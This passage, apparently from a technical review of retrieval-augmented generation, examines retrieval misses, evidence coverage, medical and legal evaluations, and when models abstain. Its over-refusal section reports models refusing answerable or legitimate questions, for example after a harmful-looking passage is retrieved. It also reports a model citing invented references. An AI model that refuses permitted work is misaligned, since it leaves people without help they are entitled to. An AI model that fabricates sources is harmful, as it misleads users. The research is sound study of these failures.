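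The threshold has to be high because many encoders place all text in a narrow region, where even unrelated passages have similarities of 0.3 to 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. After Loghmani reorganised a healthcare knowledge base of more than 2,000 documents by topic, the overlap index fell from 0.71 to 0.14 and retrieval accuracy rose from about 32% to about 82%. This is one deployment, and the reorganisation had four stages, so the reduced overlap may not account for the whole gain.

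Sorting text by topic does not separate passages that cover the same topic for different equipment. Suppose a plant has 40 valves of one type, tagged V-2101 to V-2140, each with its own torque table. The tables differ only in the tag and a few figures, so an encoder that represents overall meaning gives them almost identical vectors. When a technician asks about V-2117, its table could rank anywhere in the top 40.

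Keyword search treats each tag as a different word and would put V-2117 first, but merging the two lists can undo this. If the right table ranks first by keyword and 20th by vector, reciprocal rank fusion gives it 1/61 + 1/80 = 0.0289. A table for V-2118 that ranks second by keyword and first by vector gets 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 and ranks above it. This would happen even if the right table came third in the vector list. Keyword search can also miss an identifier before any merging, since a technician who types "V2117" without the hyphen may get no match. A more direct remedy is to store the equipment tag as a separate field and search only passages with that tag. Leung and colleagues recommend such filters for improving precision.

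The reranker can also drop a relevant passage that the search found. One of their questions was which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, received the longer sentence. The search found both judgments, but the reranker placed the passage with Price's sentence below the cut-off. The system answered that Torres's four years was longer, while correctly noting that the context did not mention Price's sentence, which was eight years. Without that information, the system should not have chosen between them.

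Finally, the model can have the right passage and fail to use it. Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) call this "information blindness" in *RAG-X*, a diagnostic method for medical systems. Leung and colleagues divide it into several types, and misinterpretation was by far the most common, with 178 errors. In one case, the model was asked for the sentences given to two defendants. It gave one defendant's sentence but reported only a right to appeal for the other.

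To test the diagnosis, Leung and colleagues improved the early stages by splitting the documents at sentence boundaries and passing more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, which raised accuracy from 73.3% to 82.8%. Errors in chunking, retrieval and reranking dropped from 560 to 246, while generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. Some questions that had first failed for lack of evidence probably failed again because the model mishandled the evidence. A team that improves its search should therefore expect a larger share of the remaining errors to come from the model misreading the right passage.

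### Measuring what the search found

Three measures describe the top $k$ passages, and all of them need a list of the facts that a complete answer must contain. Precision at $k$ is the share of those passages that support at least one fact on the list. The miss rate at $k$ is the share of questions for which no passage does. Evidence coverage at $k$ is the share of the listed facts that at least one passage supports. If $R_k(q)$ is the set of passages retrieved for question $q$, and $M_q$ is the set of facts its answer needs, then for a single question

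$$\text{precision}@k = \frac{|\{p \in R_k(q) : p \text{ supports some } m \in M_q\}|}{k}$$

$$\text{coverage}@k = \frac{|\{m \in M_q : \text{some } p \in R_k(q) \text{ supports } m\}|}{|M_q|}$$

and the researcher averages each over all questions. Suppose a system retrieves four passages for each of three questions, and each answer needs two facts.

| Question | Relevant passages in top 4 | Facts covered |
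|---|---|---|
| Torque limit for the bolts | 1 | 1 of 2 (the limit, without the footnote) |
| Inspection schedule | 2 | 1 of 2 (both passages give the same fact) |
| Gasket for V-2117 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

Three of the 12 passages are relevant, so precision at 4 is 25%. One of the three questions has no relevant passage, so the miss rate is 33%. The passages cover two of the six facts, so coverage is also 33%. The inspection question has twice the precision of the torque question but no better coverage, because its second relevant passage repeats the first. Such repetition is common; Sivakumar and colleagues found that 22% of the evidence their best system retrieved was redundant.

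Coverage comes closest to measuring what an operator needs, but it counts every fact equally, so a system that finds the 35 N·m limit but misses the footnote scores the same as one that finds only the footnote.

### The Yale-led medical evaluation

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) applied these measures in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, a study led from Yale School of Medicine. They took 100 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and 100 in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments on the passages, citations and answers. Nine of them, all medical residents or clinical fellows, judged the answers.

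The experts worked from 1,925 "must-have" statements, the facts that a correct answer needs. Human annotators had already marked these statements for the patient questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from expert explanations. The system searched with MedCPT, an encoder trained on search logs from PubMed, the database of biomedical articles. MedCPT was the most common choice in the 29 medical RAG papers that Kim and colleagues surveyed. The document store combined PubMed with Wikipedia, textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a reference work for doctors. For each question, the system put the top 16 passages into the prompt.

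Most of the evidence was missing before either model started to write. Coverage was 33% overall, 40% for patient questions and 26% for exam questions. Exam questions contain long case histories, and Kim and colleagues think the extra detail draws the search away from the main problem. They counted a passage as relevant only if it at least partly supported a must-have statement, so general background on the right disease did not count. By this standard, precision at 16 was 22%, which means an average prompt held about 3.5 relevant passages and 12.5 irrelevant ones. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant.

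The models then lost some of what the search had found. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages in its prompts, and Llama-3.1 cited 27%. Only 41% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, as were 43% of those Llama-3.1 cited. The share of must-have statements with cited support fell by nearly ten more points at this stage. Citations are an imperfect measure of which passages a model used, because it can draw on a passage without citing it. Llama-3.1 also took 38% of its references from outside the retrieved passages. The researchers could not trace 77% of those, and many had invented titles or authors.

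Retrieval made the final answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no factual error fell by 6 points from 68% for GPT-4o and by 1 point from 39.5% for Llama-3.1. The share of individual statements that were accurate fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama-3.1. The answers also included fewer of the must-have statements, with the share falling by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama-3.1.

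The table groups the must-have statements by what happened to their evidence, because an average hides the most useful result. It gives the share of each group that each model included, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
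| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the search found the evidence and the model cited it. When the search found no evidence for a statement, Llama-3.1 left out facts it had included when answering without retrieval. Irrelevant passages seem to have kept the model from using facts stored in its weights. About two-thirds of the must-have statements had no retrieved support, so the losses outweighed the gains.

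The errors that Kim and colleagues describe often began with a passage that was accurate in its own setting. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval, it took an upper limit of 25 from a passage about a different context and called the level abnormal. Asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, apparently because several retrieved studies used that as the standard dose. When Llama-3.1 was asked whether poison ivy is contagious, retrieval returned text about the DC Comics character of that name, and the model described her. An operator would notice the comic-book answer at once. The wrong prolactin limit is more dangerous because it looks like a properly sourced reference value.

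The size of the overall decline is less certain than its causes. On 200 questions, 6 points is a net loss of 12 answers and 1 point is a net loss of two. The experts also agreed only moderately on what was factual. Kim and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

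Here $D$ is the amount of disagreement. Alpha was 0.512 for factuality, which means experts disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. It was higher for completeness (0.742), the relevance of passages (0.757) and the source of a citation (0.926). Kim and colleagues reply that each expert scored all four answers to a question, so a strict expert would have been equally strict with and without retrieval. That keeps differences in strictness from distorting the comparison, but a change of under 2 points in factual statements is still too small to rely on. The findings about retrieval and selection involve much larger effects and better agreement.

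The expert judgments also cover only one retriever, MedCPT, and two models from 2024. Kim and colleagues separately tested BM25 and a newer encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, but scored those tests only by accuracy. No retriever did best on all five question sets, so the poor results do not seem limited to MedCPT.

### Filtering passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues then tested two repairs. One, evidence filtering, puts a model between the search and the prompt. Like a reranker, the model processes the question with one passage at a time, but it discards every passage it classifies as lacking supporting evidence. GPT-4o, without special training, kept only a third of the relevant passages, and 70% of what it kept was relevant. Llama-3.1-8B, after training on 3,200 expert-labelled question-passage pairs, kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of what it kept was relevant.

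In query reformulation, the model first reasons through the question without any documents, and the system then uses its draft answer as the query. The draft drops incidental details from a long case history, and it expands a short question with medical terms that are likely to appear in the right passage. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, the share of retrieved passages that the trained filter judged relevant rose from 13% to 32%. Simply adding related words does not have the same effect. *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mala, Gezici and Giannotti) expanded queries with synonyms and related terms from WordNet, a lexical database. The gains were marginal and precision sometimes fell, partly because many words have several meanings.

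Reformulation and filtering work best together, since reformulation brings in more relevant passages and filtering removes some of the noise. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, with 16 passages retrieved.

| Question set | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Filtering and reformulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
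| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

Kim and colleagues highlight larger gains, such as 12 points on MedMCQA, but they chose the best of six values of $k$ using the test questions themselves, which inflates the gains. GPT-4o gained at most 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA, and nothing on the other three benchmarks, where it already scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) supports the general approach. In its tests on MedQA, with retrieval from textbooks, the most effective design combined vector search, query reformulation and a cross-encoder reranker.

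Multiple-choice accuracy does not measure the harm these repairs might do in practice. The trained filter still discards a third of the relevant passages, and one of those could contain the exception to a limit. If the draft answer is wrong, reformulation may lead the system to search for passages that agree with the mistake.

### Why retrieval helps in some medical studies

Sivakumar and colleagues tested retrieval on 59 questions about guidelines from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention. Retrieval raised accuracy from 35% to 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 69% for gemma-2-9b, but only from 50% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B. The document store held just 11 guidelines, and experts had written the questions about details in them, so there was little text to search and the models were unlikely to know the answers already. Llama-3.1 reached only 54%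 with a whole guideline in the prompt, compared with 71% with three well-chosen passages.

The scoring in this test was generous. An answer could pass with a semantic similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference, so "45 N·m" might well pass if the reference were "35 N·m". Sivakumar and colleagues also classed 33.9% of responses in their experiments as lucky guesses, where the system answered correctly even though the search had not found the answer. If accuracy is the only measure, these responses count as successes, but they give no assurance that the system would answer correctly after a guideline changes.

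Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, found almost no benefit from retrieval on medical questions. They tested five open-weight models on ten question sets, with four search methods and four document stores. Retrieval usually changed scores by no more than 1 or 2 points. The main exception was BioASQ, whose questions experts base on PubMed literature. With PubMed abstracts as the store, Llama-3.1-8B's score for overlap with the reference wording rose from 21.65 to 27.43. On three multiple-choice sets, the same model averaged 82.8% without retrieval and at best 80.9% with it.

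Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude from the flat scores that the main bottleneck is the models' weak use of evidence. But scores would be equally flat if the passages lacked the answers, as most did in the Yale-led evaluation by Kim and colleagues. The two studies' baselines also differ too much for their results to be pooled. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study but 52.8% in the Yale-led one, and a model that starts higher has less room to improve.

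Earlier studies were generally more favourable. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which retrieval multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.35, which would raise accuracy from 60% to about 67%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite gains of up to 18% from the 2024 MedRAG project, which tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Those models contained less medical knowledge, so textbook passages added more. The results are consistent if retrieval helps only when the store contains the answer in a form the search can find and the model could not answer correctly without retrieval. The second condition is met less and less often for textbook medicine.

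A model almost certainly hasn't learned a plant's own torque tables, so the finding that retrieval lowered GPT-4o's scores on licensing questions is of little use to a technician. The miss rate and the coverage are the relevant measures, and each plant would have to measure them on its own manuals.

Kim, Nourbakhsh and Sivakumar tested models that are now two years old. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* summarises a 2026 comparison of newer models in *Nature Medicine*, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outscored two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on every evaluation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their underlying models and instructions. Newer models may well be better at picking the relevant passages out of a crowded prompt, but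 they still can't use a passage that the search missed.

### Assigning blame in a Korean legal system

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, tried to separate the effects of search, reranking and generation in legal question answering. They used 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the Ministry of Economy and Finance, along with the ministry's expert replies. They tested all 12 combinations of three search methods, two rerankers and two models, GPT-4o and the Korean-language model EXAONE-3.5. Each system retrieved 200 candidates from 41,389 passages of law, reranked them and gave the model the top 20.

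For 52% to 56% of the questions, the 200 candidates included none of the provisions the ministry's expert had cited. The true miss rate may be somewhat lower, because another provision could sometimes support the same answer. Citizens describe their situation in everyday words and statutes use formal terms, so neither keyword search nor vector search matches the two well. With hybrid search, reranking raised the share of cited provisions in the top 20 from 17% to 29%, but it could not recover provisions the search had missed.

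Retrieval improved the answers a little. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the expert's conclusion and reasoning, and it marked 10.4% of its own answers correct without retrieval and 12.5% to 13.8% with it. For EXAONE-3.5, the share marked correct rose by only 2 to 5 points. The share marked incorrect fell from 59% to between 24% and 28%, but most of the answers no longer marked incorrect became "inconclusive", meaning that the judge changed its verdict when the two answers appeared in the opposite order.

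To assign blame, Kim and Lee fitted a logistic regression for each system:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Recall@200} + \beta_2\,\text{NDCG@20}$$

Recall@200 is the share of the expert's provisions that appear among the 200 candidates. NDCG@20 scores the order of the top 20 from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant provisions near the top. The study ran the same regression for two other outcomes, whether the conclusion alone matched and whether the answer was plainly incorrect, which gave 36 estimates for each measure.

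Better ranking was significantly associated with better answers in 18 of the 36 estimates, at the 5% level. In one GPT-4o system, moving from the worst ranking to a perfect one multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about five. Kim and Lee also report that retrieving more of the relevant law (higher recall) made answers worse, which they attribute to information overload. The evidence for this effect is thin, because only four of the 36 estimates for recall were significant and about two would be by chance. Information overload also doesn't fit the study's design, because the model received 20 passages whether recall was high or low.

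Kim and Lee also used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each wrong answer. It attributed 71% to 73% of the errors in the GPT-4o systems to misinterpretation of the law and 26% to 28% to bad retrieval. For two of the six EXAONE-3.5 systems, it attributed about 60% to retrieval. Its instructions included the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages, so it could not check whether the right provision had reached the answering model. The low share for retrieval is hard to reconcile with a search that found none of the expert's provisions for more than half the questions. If a model never received the governing article and reasoned from a neighbouring one, its answer alone would suggest that it had misread the law.

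## Insufficient evidence and the failure to abstain

For more than half the questions in the Korean legal test, the search found none of the provisions that the ministry's expert had cited. The fourth premise of the case for retrieval is that the model abstains when the passages don't contain the answer. To test this, researchers first have to decide which sets of passages contain an answer.

### What counts as enough

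*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave a definition that later work has built on, in which retrieved passages are sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in them. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient.

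A passage can be relevant without being sufficient. A page on how to service a valve is relevant to a question about its torque limit, but it is insufficient if it doesn't give the limit. Relevance labels can also make a sufficient context look insufficient. Benchmarks usually mark a few "gold" passages for each question, and evaluators may assume that a context without one can't support an answer. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) tested that assumption with four search methods in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* and found that 28% to 72% of the contexts with no gold passage still contained the answer, depending on the method. The share was highest for the best search method, presumably because it found good passages that nobody had labelled. An evaluator who relied on the labels would have counted many correct answers as failures to abstain.

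Sufficiency also differs from entailment, which tests whether the passages support a known answer. A live system has no known answer when a technician types a question, so it needs a test that works without one, such as sufficiency. Because this test doesn't use the correct answer, passages containing a wrong one can pass it. If the search returns only the torque table from revision 3, the context is sufficient for "45 N·m", and a model that abstains exactly when the context is insufficient will still give the outdated limit.

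Joren and colleagues work through several cases where it is hard to judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question. In a multi-step question, the passages must supply every link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born, but the passages become sufficient if they add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. An ambiguous question can have sufficient context if the passages separate its possible meanings and answer each one. If the question is what sport Mia plays, and the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, a model can answer for both. When the passages themselves are ambiguous, they must also contain enough information to resolve the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there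 is a Paris in Texas, but mention of a weekend train from Paris to Marseille shows that the country is France.

The valve's torque table, with its footnote, resembles the case of the two Mias because the technician has not said whether the threads are oiled, and the table covers both conditions. But if chunking has separated the footnote from the table, the remaining "35 N·m" is still a plausible answer, so the context is labeled sufficient even though the exception is missing.

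*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that the label is also all-or-nothing. If a technician asks for both limits and the passages give only the dry one, the system should answer one part of the question and abstain on the other, stating 35 N·m for dry threads and adding that the passages don't give the figure for oiled threads.

### The automatic rater

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-and-context pairs by hand, recording whether each context was sufficient to answer its question. They chose hard pairs, in which the passages often mentioned the right names without settling the question. They then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. They prompted the model to list the smaller questions that lead to an answer, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, and to answer each one before giving a verdict. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt,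 matched the human label on 93% of the pairs. With so few pairs, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. An entailment model that was also given the reference answer reached 83%, and labelled more than a quarter of the sufficient contexts insufficient.

The researchers used Gemini to label three larger question sets.

| Question set | Questions used | Passages | Sufficient context |
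|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA, on facts that change over time | 452 | Web pages chosen by hand to support the answer | 77.4% |
| Musique, which needs two to four linked facts | 500 | 20 snippets supplied with each question | 44.6% |
| HotpotQA, on Wikipedia, often needing linked facts | 500 | Top five snippets from a search | About 44% |

Even with passages that someone had picked for the purpose, more than a fifth of the FreshQA questions lacked enough evidence.

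### What models did without enough evidence

Models abstained less often when they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident.

These totals are weaker evidence than they look because they include questions that the passages answer, where retrieval is supposed to turn "I don't know" into an answer. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where models are often right not to answer from memory because the facts change. The better test is what models do when the context is insufficient, which the table shows for the 52 pairs that human labellers judged insufficient.

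| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Each model abstained at least half the time, so the safeguard worked, but not reliably. The last column estimates $P(W \mid F)$, the chance of a wrong answer once the evidence has failed, for cases where the search is at fault. The invented example that introduced the argument for retrieval assumed a chance of one in five. Three of the five models did considerably worse, although with only 52 pairs, a single question changes a model's rate by about two percentage points. On the larger sets, Joren and colleagues found that models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when a question needed several linked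 facts.

Even on the 63 hand-labelled pairs with sufficient context, the models answered wrongly between 3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 25% (Gemma) of the time.

### The cost of always abstaining

Abstaining whenever the automatic rater finds the context insufficient would discard many correct answers. On the larger datasets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. In Musique, the rater found the context insufficient for 55.4% of questions, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of these correctly. Abstaining on all of them would have discarded correct answers to 34% of all Musique questions and prevented wrong answers to at most 21%.

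Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. Some remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without any passages, and they found other reasons when they reviewed examples. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. The passages may supply one fact needed for the answer while the model already knows the other, or the model may correctly guess the meaning of an ambiguous question. In some cases, the rater or the grader had made a mistake.

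Few of these reasons apply to a plant's own manuals, which the model has probably never seen. A "yes" that is right half the time is also no use to someone asking whether a line is isolated. On the hand-labelled pairs, which Joren and colleagues describe as depending heavily on their context, only 8% to 23% of the answers given without enough evidence were right. The strict rule therefore loses the fewest correct answers where the model has seen the least relevant material, which is also where an operator most needs the rule.

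### Choosing when to answer

Joren and colleagues propose a softer rule that combines the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct. For commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, because sampling would cost too much. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper rater, supplied the sufficiency label. It splits the passages into chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the context sufficient if any single chunk is, so it may wrongly label the context insufficient when parts of the answer are in different chunks.

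A logistic regression turns the two signals into one score. Joren and colleagues fit it to predict wrong answers. Written for right ones, it is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)}}$$

where $c$ is the confidence, $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and the fitted weights $\beta$ set how much each counts. The system answers if the score is above a threshold and abstains if it is below. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate, the share of questions that get an answer, and should raise the accuracy of the answers that remain.

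Suppose a plant tries this on 100 questions (the figures are invented). The model would correctly answer 38 of the 40 questions with sufficient context and high confidence, 15 of the 20 with sufficient context and low confidence, 11 of the 20 with insufficient context and high confidence, and 3 of the 20 with insufficient context and low confidence.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given | Right answers withheld |
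|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 67 | 33 | 67% | 0 |
| 80, leaving out those with neither | 64 | 16 | 80% | 3 |
| 60, only with sufficient context | 53 | 7 | 88% | 14 |
| 40, with both | 38 | 2 | 95% | 29 |

Between the first row and the last, wrong answers fall from 33 to 2, but 29 right answers are also lost. With 60 questions answered, using the sufficiency label gives higher accuracy than using confidence alone. A rule based only on confidence could answer the 40 questions with both signals and the 20 with high confidence but too little evidence. It would get 49 right, an accuracy of 82% instead of 88%.

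The measured gains were at best of similar size. On HotpotQA, adding the label to confidence raised accuracy by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B at the lowest answer rates, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at an answer rate of about 70%. On Musique, the label did not improve Gemma's results, and the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so low confidence already identified most of its errors. The method can rank a model's correct answers higher, but it needs a fair number of them to be useful.

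One reason to rate the passages separately is that the answer may reveal little about whether they are sufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) uses test questions about fabricated news, so that no model can know the answers from training. Four methods that use a generated answer ranked the sufficient passages above the insufficient ones only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

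### Training a model to abstain

Joren and colleagues also tried to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to abstain. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions with their passages, and in one version changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions with insufficient context. On Musique, the original model had abstained on 11.8% of questions and answered 59.4% wrongly. The version trained with "I don't know" abstained on only 2.2% and was wrong on 74.8%. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA. Training on the reference answers alone eliminated abstention. It also raised correct answers on Musique from 28.8% to 31.4% but lowered them on HotpotQA from 46.6% to 43.4%. Part of the cause may be that the researchers kept the saved version of each model with the most correct answers, a criterion that does not reward abstaining.

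Whether a model learns to abstain depends heavily on its training examples. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained T5, an older language model, to abstain by pairing questions with random passages. It abstained on 98.0% of questions when the test passage was also random, but on only 1.1% when the passage discussed the subject of the question without answering it. The model had apparently learned to notice a change of topic, which is little help in practice because a search engine returns passages on the right topic. Adding unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data raised the 1.1% rate to 99.9%. People wrote those questions to fit the topic of a passage that doesn't answer them.

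That near-perfect score covers only unanswerable questions, and a model that always abstained would have scored even higher. *GRACE* (2026) describes training data with roughly equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient contexts, both containing realistic distracting passages so that a model can't tell them apart by superficial signs.

### Measurements since 2024

A larger and newer test seems to contradict the 2024 result. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions built from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. Some models were tested with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, which made 40 configurations. The search covered the wiki's pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Those pages contained the answers to 700 questions, and the other 300 were about things added later. On the 300 unanswerable questions, the average rate of correct abstention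 rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with a single search.

A likely explanation for the difference is that the two studies measured different quantities. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions on all questions, which should fall when retrieval works, while Thakur and colleagues counted them only where abstaining was right. Retrieved passages can lead a model to answer more questions overall and still abstain more often on the ones it can't answer. In 33 of the 40 configurations, retrieval raised both correct abstention and attempts at answerable questions. Newer models are probably not the reason for the difference. Across all 27 models, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and release date or, among the open models, size. Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024, improved as much as most, from 17.7% to 73.7%.

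After a single search, the model still supplied an answer in about 30% of responses to unanswerable questions, and it denied the premise in another 13.8%. For example, when asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item was not recognised in the game and would give 0 points. The item gives 4 points and had been added after the cut-off. In a plant, the same failure could occur if a valve was installed after the last update of the document store and the system told a technician that no such valve exists. The test prompt did not warn models that newer items might exist, and such a warning might reduce these denials.

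Individual models varied widely, as a selection from the results shows.

| Model, after one search | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B, fine-tuned to abstain | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% |
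| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% |

Gemma's result is probably inflated, because Gemma also screened the questions and kept only those whose passages it judged not to contain the answer. The test also left out the largest commercial models, and one game's wiki can't represent every kind of document. Still, Qwen3-Next was more accurate than Gemma on the answerable questions, at 72.0% to 69.5%, so a team that compared the two by accuracy alone would pick it, even though it was by far the worst model in the table at abstaining.

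Query rewriting and reranking, which raised accuracy in the medical tests, lowered correct abstention for all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tried them on, probably because they bring in passages that look closer to an answer. Allowing up to two more rounds of searching cut the average rate of correct abstention to 46.4%. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also discusses this problem for agents.

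*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or its passages. Some changes removed a needed fact, and others added a contradiction, an ambiguity or a false premise. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason for it. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with one document, 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, 47.4%.

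Those scores understate how often models declined, since a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. Missing information was among the easiest defects for models to identify, although they also cited it when the problem was something else. The hardest was a mismatch in the level of detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the passage gives two people's salaries. An operator could face the same problem with a manual that lists a limit for a valve family but not for the specific valve.

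More reasoning has not solved the problem. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 reasoning tokens improved its refusals by less than a percentage point. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that, in tests without retrieval, training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. In the Minecraft test, which used retrieval, the effect varied by model.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that, at least with small models, a plain instruction to abstain helps when the evidence is missing but not when a passage is misleading.

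### Over-refusal

Attempts to prevent wrong answers often increase over-refusal, which is abstaining when the evidence supports an answer. In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those answerable questions contained a slight flaw that should not stop a competent model from answering, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to over-refuse more (correlation −0.78). *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports a strong tendency to over-refuse in Claude models and in small ones such as Llama-3.1-8B.

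Sufficiency raters can also be biased towards rejection. On HotpotQA, the rater in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted 6.4% of insufficient contexts but rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. In that system a rejection leads to another search, which takes some time. If it led to a refusal, the operator would lose almost a third of the answers that the passages could support.

Irrelevant passages can also make a model refuse questions that it could answer from its weights. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave Qwen-2.5-7B ten irrelevant passages with each question. The model refused 35.5% of the questions that it knew how to answer, compared with none when it had no passages. R-tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it tends to get wrong, raised the rate to 67.8%. Training with irrelevant passages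 in the prompt, and with the right answer as the target whenever the model knew it, lowered the rate to 27.0%.

Zhou and colleagues then added a check on the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. The system can fall back on the model's own knowledge if the passages seem only to have confused it, and may refuse only if the model seems unable to answer with or without them. For the model trained with irrelevant passages, this cut over-refusal from 46.2% with a single uncertainty threshold to 17.6%. The share of responses that were either correct answers or proper refusals rose from 67.3% to 72.9%.

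Whether that is an improvement depends on what the operator needs. If a model could answer a trivia question correctly from its weights, refusing to answer is a loss. But a mechanic who must follow an approved manual needs the figure from the manual, and a figure from the model's weights is unacceptable even if it is right. By that standard, many of the refusals that Zhou and colleagues count as errors would be correct.

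A model trained to avoid dangerous subjects may refuse a legitimate question because a retrieved passage looks harmful, not because evidence is missing. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixing a harmful passage with harmless ones could double the refusal rate. A chemical plant's safety sheets describe toxic and explosive substances, so a model could well refuse to tell an operator how to contain a leak.

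The cost of a refusal depends on what the operator can do next. Let $D$ be the cost of getting no answer, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong one, and $p$ the chance that the system's answer is right. If the operator will act without checking, answering is the better choice when $(1-p)L < D$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{D}{L}$$

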